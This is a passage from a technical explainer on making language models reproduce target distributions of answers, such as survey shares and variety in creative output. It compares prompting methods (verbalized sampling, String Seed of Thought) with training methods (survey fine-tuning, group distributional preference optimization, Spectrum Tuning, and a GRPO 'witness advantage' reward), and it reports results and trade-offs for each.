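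Either way, the model shows variety that doesn't appear when it is asked for a single response. After preference training, a version of Llama 3.1 70B kept 24% of its base model's variety in poems when Zhang and colleagues asked for one at a time, and 67% when they used verbalized sampling. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones and lost less quality. The main drawback is that the model writes five responses for a user who may want only one.

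The evidence that verbalized sampling helps models match target proportions is mixed. In simulated conversations about giving to a children's charity, it brought the spread of donations closer to that of real people, and GPT-4.1 using it did about as well as a much smaller model trained on the real conversations. But when Arabi and colleagues asked their small model to sample from stated distributions, verbalized sampling lowered its median excess total variation (the distance beyond sampling noise) only from 0.589 to 0.518.

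### String Seed of Thought

Models are very predictable when they pick a random number, so *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) instead prompts the model to write a long random string and then manipulate it to choose an answer.

Suppose the model writes "k7Qz". Each character has a standard numerical code, and the codes for these four are 107, 55, 81 and 122. They add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. If remainders 0 to 4 mean A, 5 to 7 mean B and 8 or 9 mean C, the answer is B.

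Adding up many characters removes most of the bias in each one. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers by whether the sum is even or odd, and 70% of its characters have even codes. With one character, the split would be 70/30. With five independent characters, the chance of an even sum is

$$\frac{1 + (0.7 - 0.3)^5}{2} = 0.505$$

Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable calculation also works when the characters in a string influence each other, as they do in a model's output, provided no character is too predictable.

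The experiments tested five models on stated targets, with 100 runs per test. When asked to flip a coin that lands tails 70% of the time, GPT-4o had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.117 from the target, the same as a model that always says tails. The new prompt reduced this to 0.010, compared with 0.002 for a random number generator. When the target was three options with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, the prompt reduced the divergence of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 0.050 to 0.004, compared with 0.003 for the generator. The prompt also let a model break even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves.

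The method can also increase variety in open-ended answers. Across eight responses to each NoveltyBench request, DeepSeek-R1's average number of distinct answers rose from 4.7 to 6.2. Raising the temperature to 1 gave 5.6. For creative requests, the model often made a template and used different parts of the string to fill in the details.

Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the calculation wrong. Larger ones sometimes take a shortcut, such as using only the first character of the string, which brings the bias back. The method also can't supply missing proportions, so a model with a wrong estimate of the city's opinions will sample from the wrong distribution. A program can draw from a known list more exactly and with less compute, so String Seed of Thought is most useful when the developer controls only the prompt.

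### Training on survey results

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can correct the probabilities themselves. The simplest version uses the prediction penalty described earlier, with the survey's shares as the target. Each training step changes an answer's score in proportion to its target share minus the model's probability for it. If the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and the target is 50%, 30% and 20%, the step lowers A's score by 0.48 units and raises B's and C's by 0.29 and 0.19. The changes shrink as the model approaches the target and stop when it gets there. If a developer trained on only the most popular answer, A's target would be 100% and its score would keep rising.

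Suh and colleagues used this method to train the SubPOP models. Each prompt named a group, and the target was set separately for each group and question. They started from base models, which earlier work had found to be better at this task than assistants. On questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs, training reduced their largest model's error from 0.160 to 0.096. A fresh sample of people would have an error of about 0.033, so training removed about half of the avoidable error.

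The main difficulty is the amount of data needed. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it, but further gains came slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce one model's error on Pew questions from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the error of a fresh sample of people.

Plain fine-tuning also helps models that start out as assistants. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same question are identical, and divides the model's chance by that of the people it should match. For the street question, two random residents give the same answer 38% of the time, while a model that always answers A does so 100% of the time, so the ratio is 2.6. Before training, three of four small assistants had median ratios between 1.6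 and 2.9 on surveys. After training on enough data, all four had ratios close to 1 on all three surveys.

The paper also proves that a small KL from the target guarantees nearly the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety without being close to the target. One that answers 20/30/50 has a ratio of exactly 1, although it has swapped the shares of A and C.

### Matching positions in longer answers

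Longer answers need a different approach because there is no survey data on how often each paragraph should appear. Developers often train on such answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. When people disagree, the pairs conflict. If 50 supporters of A prefer a paragraph for A to one for C, and 20 supporters of C prefer the reverse, the effects partly cancel, but the paragraph for A still becomes more likely relative to the one for C because A has more supporters.

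*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) shows this happening in two small models. During DPO training, the models increasingly favored the responses that people with the most common view preferred. From the start, the models also favored the responses that people with the least common view liked less, and this got worse during training.

Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, has the model write a label for a position first and then a response that expresses it. The probability of a response y to a request x is then

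$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\, p(y \mid b, x)$$

where b is the position. One part of the training matches the label probabilities to the survey's shares. The other part uses preference pairs, but only within a chosen position. Once the model has written the label for C, the paragraph for C is the right one, and A's supporters no longer pull against it. This builds the software method's two steps, drawing a position and then writing for it, into the model.

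The new method narrowed the gap between the models' positions and the target, while DPO widened it. Yao and colleagues tested the method on opinions from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and on movie reviews, where the star rating served as the position. However, their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 generated the opinion conversations. The method also requires a position label for every training response. A developer who has only comparisons between responses could use the pairwise-calibrated reward models described earlier.

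Some researchers try to match the form of people's writing rather than their positions. *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sorts human responses by language, setting, type and length, gives each category equal weight in training, then adds a preference stage that favors responses with typical human features. One of its two stages had the best overall score in seven of eight comparisons. But on a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, ordinary fine-tuning beat both stages for all four models in English. The preference stage also left two models' Chinese responses further from human norms than they were before any training.

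### Spectrum Tuning

All of these training methods target one kind of task. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning to teach the general skill of producing a described distribution. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from numerical distributions. The training works as follows:

1. Choose a task and write a description of it, such as "answers from one person to a survey".
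2. Add several examples from the task in random order. Each has an output, and some have an input, such as the survey question.
3. Leave out the description in 20% of cases, so that the model also learns to work from examples alone.
4. Have the model predict the whole sequence, but apply the prediction penalty only to the outputs. If there is no description, skip the first output too, since nothing indicates what it should be.
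5. Go through the data only once, because repetition encourages a model to memorize particular examples.

The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to narrow the range. If the first three answers come from someone who distrusts the government, the model should adjust its prediction for the fourth.

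Sorensen, Newman and colleagues trained three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on datasets whose sources were not in the training data. On seven datasets with known distributions, the tuned models were closer to the target than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, level in 10 and worse in one. The ordinary assistants did much worse. On GlobalOpinionQA, Google's Gemma 3 had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the assistant.

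These figures exclude invalid answers, so they don't show a serious weakness of base models. When given only a description, the base models put about half of their probability on answers outside the permitted list. The tuned models put over 90% on valid answers, nearly as much as the assistants.

Calibration also improved in most cases. In tests of predicting individuals' choices, the tuned model's confidence was the closest to its accuracy in 9 of 15 comparisons. On World Values Survey questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.6 percentage points for the tuned version of Gemma and 22 points for the assistant version. Accuracy changed little. It matched the base model's in 10 of 15 cases, improved in three and fell in two.

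The largest gains were in yield, the number of distinct valid outputs in 100 attempts. Given only a description, the tuned Gemma averaged 40.5, compared with 6.2 for the better of its base and assistant versions. Llama's yield rose from 24.0 to 37.4, and Qwen's from 10.1 to 32.2.

However, the tuned models were less capable than the assistant models. Their general abilities were roughly those of their base models, and they often ignored exact requirements such as "in five words". The method therefore suits a company that generates synthetic data better than one that runs a public chatbot.

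### Why one score for the whole group teaches nothing

Reinforcement learning could instead start from a finished assistant and change only how often it gives each kind of response. A popular method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each request, the model produces a group of responses, each response gets a reward, and training subtracts the group's average from each reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

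A model learns nothing when each response's reward is the negative of its group's distance from the target. This is the obvious reward to try, because proportions belong to the group, but it gives every response in the group the same score. Suppose the target is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and a model's five responses are A, A, A, A and B. The group's total variation distance (TV) from the target is 0.3, so every response gets a reward of −0.3. The group's average reward is also −0.3, so subtracting it leaves every response with zero. The same happens however close the group is to the target.

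Arabi and colleagues tried to fix this by dividing 256 responses into four groups and comparing the groups' scores. This gives nonzero rewards, but a B still gets the same reward as the As in its group, even when there are too many As and too few Bs. On most of the training tasks, the median error was the same after training as before.

### Deriving the witness advantage

What the model needs is a separate reward for each answer, which depends on whether that answer is too common or too rare. To find one, Arabi and colleagues start from the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target:

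$$D = \sum_y (p_y - t_y)^2$$

Here p_y is the model's probability for answer y and t_y is its target share. Training adjusts the model's weights, so we need to know how D changes with them. Writing ∇ for the rate of change with respect to the weights, and using the fact that ∇p_y = p_y ∇ln p_y, we get

$$\nabla D = \sum_y 2(p_y - t_y)\, \nabla p_y = \sum_y p_y \cdot 2(p_y - t_y)\, \nabla \ln p_y$$

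The last sum is an average over the answers the model gives, since each answer y appears with probability p_y. GRPO changes the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. To make D fall, the reward for answer y should therefore be 2(t_y − p_y), which is positive when the model gives y too rarely and negative when it gives y too often.

The model's exact probability is usually unknown, so Arabi and colleagues estimate it from the other responses in the group. The result is the witness advantage:

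$$A_i = 2\,(\text{target share of answer } i - \text{its share among the other samples})$$

The name comes from statistics, where a "witness function" identifies where two distributions differ. For the group with four As and one B, the rewards are:

| Response | Share among the other four | Witness advantage | After subtracting the average (−0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each A | 75% | 2(0.50 − 0.75) = −0.50 | −0.22 |
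| B | 0% | 2(0.30 − 0) = +0.60 | +0.88 |

Training now makes A less likely and B more likely. The count for each response excludes that response. If the B were included in its own count, its share would be 20% and its reward only 0.2, which would tend to keep rare answers rare. Subtracting the average brings back a little of this bias, but with groups of 64 it can shift the ideal result by at most 0.016 in TV.

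C didn't appear in this group, so it gets no reward of its own. If it appeared once in another group of five, its reward would be +0.40 before the subtraction. Only answers that the model produces can be rewarded, so a model that no longer produces a minority view at all may need supervised training first.

The size of the reward also matters. A simpler version gave +1 to every answer that was too rare and −1 to every answer that was too common. It worked about as well on most tasks but failed on distributions with many rare answers. An answer with a target of 0.1% keeps getting a positive reward on average until the model gives it about 1.1% of the time.

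### What the witness advantage achieved

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families of distributions, such as biased coins. They then tested it on 100 targets from five other families. The last two columns of the table show scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions:

| Method | Median excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
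|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Training with the witness advantage took about an hour on a single graphics processor and removed 36% of the error with no significant loss of ability. Supervised training on the same targets lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval, but it did better on targets close to the training data. On new settings of familiar distributions, such as a coin with a different bias, its median excess TV was 0.094, compared with 0.161 for the witness advantage. Supervised training may do less damage in other setups. The Spectrum Tuning models roughly kept their original abilities, although they were base models and so had less instruction-following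 skill to lose.

An excess TV of 0.376 is still far above the limit of 0.03 suggested earlier for the street question. Results were much better when the training tasks resembled the final use. Arabi and colleagues trained the model on draws from urns of colored balls and on GlobalOpinionQA questions, with the percentages in the prompt. On new prompts of both kinds, the median excess TV fell to 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the best temperature setting. Training also removed 61% to 72% of the error on book preferences, a task the model had not been trained on. When the prompts left out the percentages, so that the model had to infer them from clues such as the respondent's country, training removed 56% to 69% of the error. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

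These are strong results for one to three hours of computing, but they come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method as tested also requires a finite list of answers that a parser can recognize. Arabi and colleagues suggest extending it to free text by giving partial credit for similar responses, but they have not yet tested this.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* also adds distribution matching to GRPO, but its target gives each response a probability based on its reward. This suits a developer who wants several good solutions to a hard problem. On a set of optimization problems, the method raised solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% of the best known. A target based on reward can't reproduce the distribution of answers to a survey, because an opinion's popularity isn't a measure of its quality.

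### Whether matching carries over

Developers already have the answers to the questions in a model's training data, so they usually want the model to match its target on other questions also. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026) tests how far matching extends beyond the training questions in a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

A trained model generalizes most easily to new questions of the same kind. After supervised training on part of OpinionQA, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on unseen ones, compared with 0.22 before training and 0.17 with the best single temperature. Training on one topic also improved alignment on other topics in all but one combination. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, probably because people's views on these subjects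 tend to be related.

Training also improves the match for groups that are not in the training data. SubPOP's training data included no groups defined by age, but Suh and colleagues found that training still removed about 45% of the avoidable error for age groups, almost as much as the 47% for groups in the data. The trained model also adjusted its predictions to the group in the prompt. Its predictions for one level of education fitted people with a similar level better than people with a very different one, which was not true before training. All of these groups were American, so the result is weak evidence about countries that the training data leaves out.

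Free text is harder to match. Training on open-ended Family Feud questions reduced the average TV on unseen questions by only 0.07, to 0.67. On 20% of the unseen questions, the trained model still gave no answer that matched any of the public's. The study used only a tenth of the questions for training, so more data might help.

Another result suggests that training a model to match a target distribution on multiple-choice questions may not affect its longer answers. After the OpinionQA training, the study compared the model's answers to eight ordinary questions, including its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, with the original model's. It used 100 responses to each question and found no discernible difference. The comparison was informal, but it gives developers reason to doubt that training on multiple-choice answers will make longer answers more balanced.

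The side effects of training were hard to predict. The OpinionQA training lowered MMLU scores on almost all of the subjects shown, while the Family Feud training raised them. But the model also learned to stop early after the Family Feud training. It cut off about a third of its short stories and consistently ended its jokes before the punchline.

### Choosing a method

A developer should start with the simplest method that could work and move to a more complex one only if it fails a test on questions held back from training. The test should use the same kind of answer as the finished product, such as paragraphs for a model that will write paragraphs. After any training, the developer should repeat tests of general ability and read some ordinary responses, since a benchmark score wouldn't have revealed the missing punchlines.

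| Situation | Method to try first | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers come from a list and the percentages are known | A software draw | Simulated people hold combinations of views that real people rarely hold |
| Answers come from a list but no survey exists | Stated percentages and a software draw | The percentages miss a small check survey by more than its sampling error |
| Stories, ideas and other open-ended work | A list of several responses, then verbalized sampling | The same ideas return in every list, or quality drops |
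| The developer can change only the prompt, and the model is capable | String Seed of Thought | The model uses only part of the string or makes arithmetic mistakes |
| Many survey results, and a need to predict new questions or groups | Supervised training on the shares | Changing the group in the prompt barely changes the answers |
| Long responses with labeled positions | Group Distributional Preference Optimization | The labels match the target but the text doesn't match the labels |
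| Many different tasks, with no need for a chatbot | Spectrum Tuning | The model ignores exact instructions |
| An assistant that has to sample from listed answers and keep its other abilities | The witness advantage | Rare answers never appear during training, so their share stays at zero |
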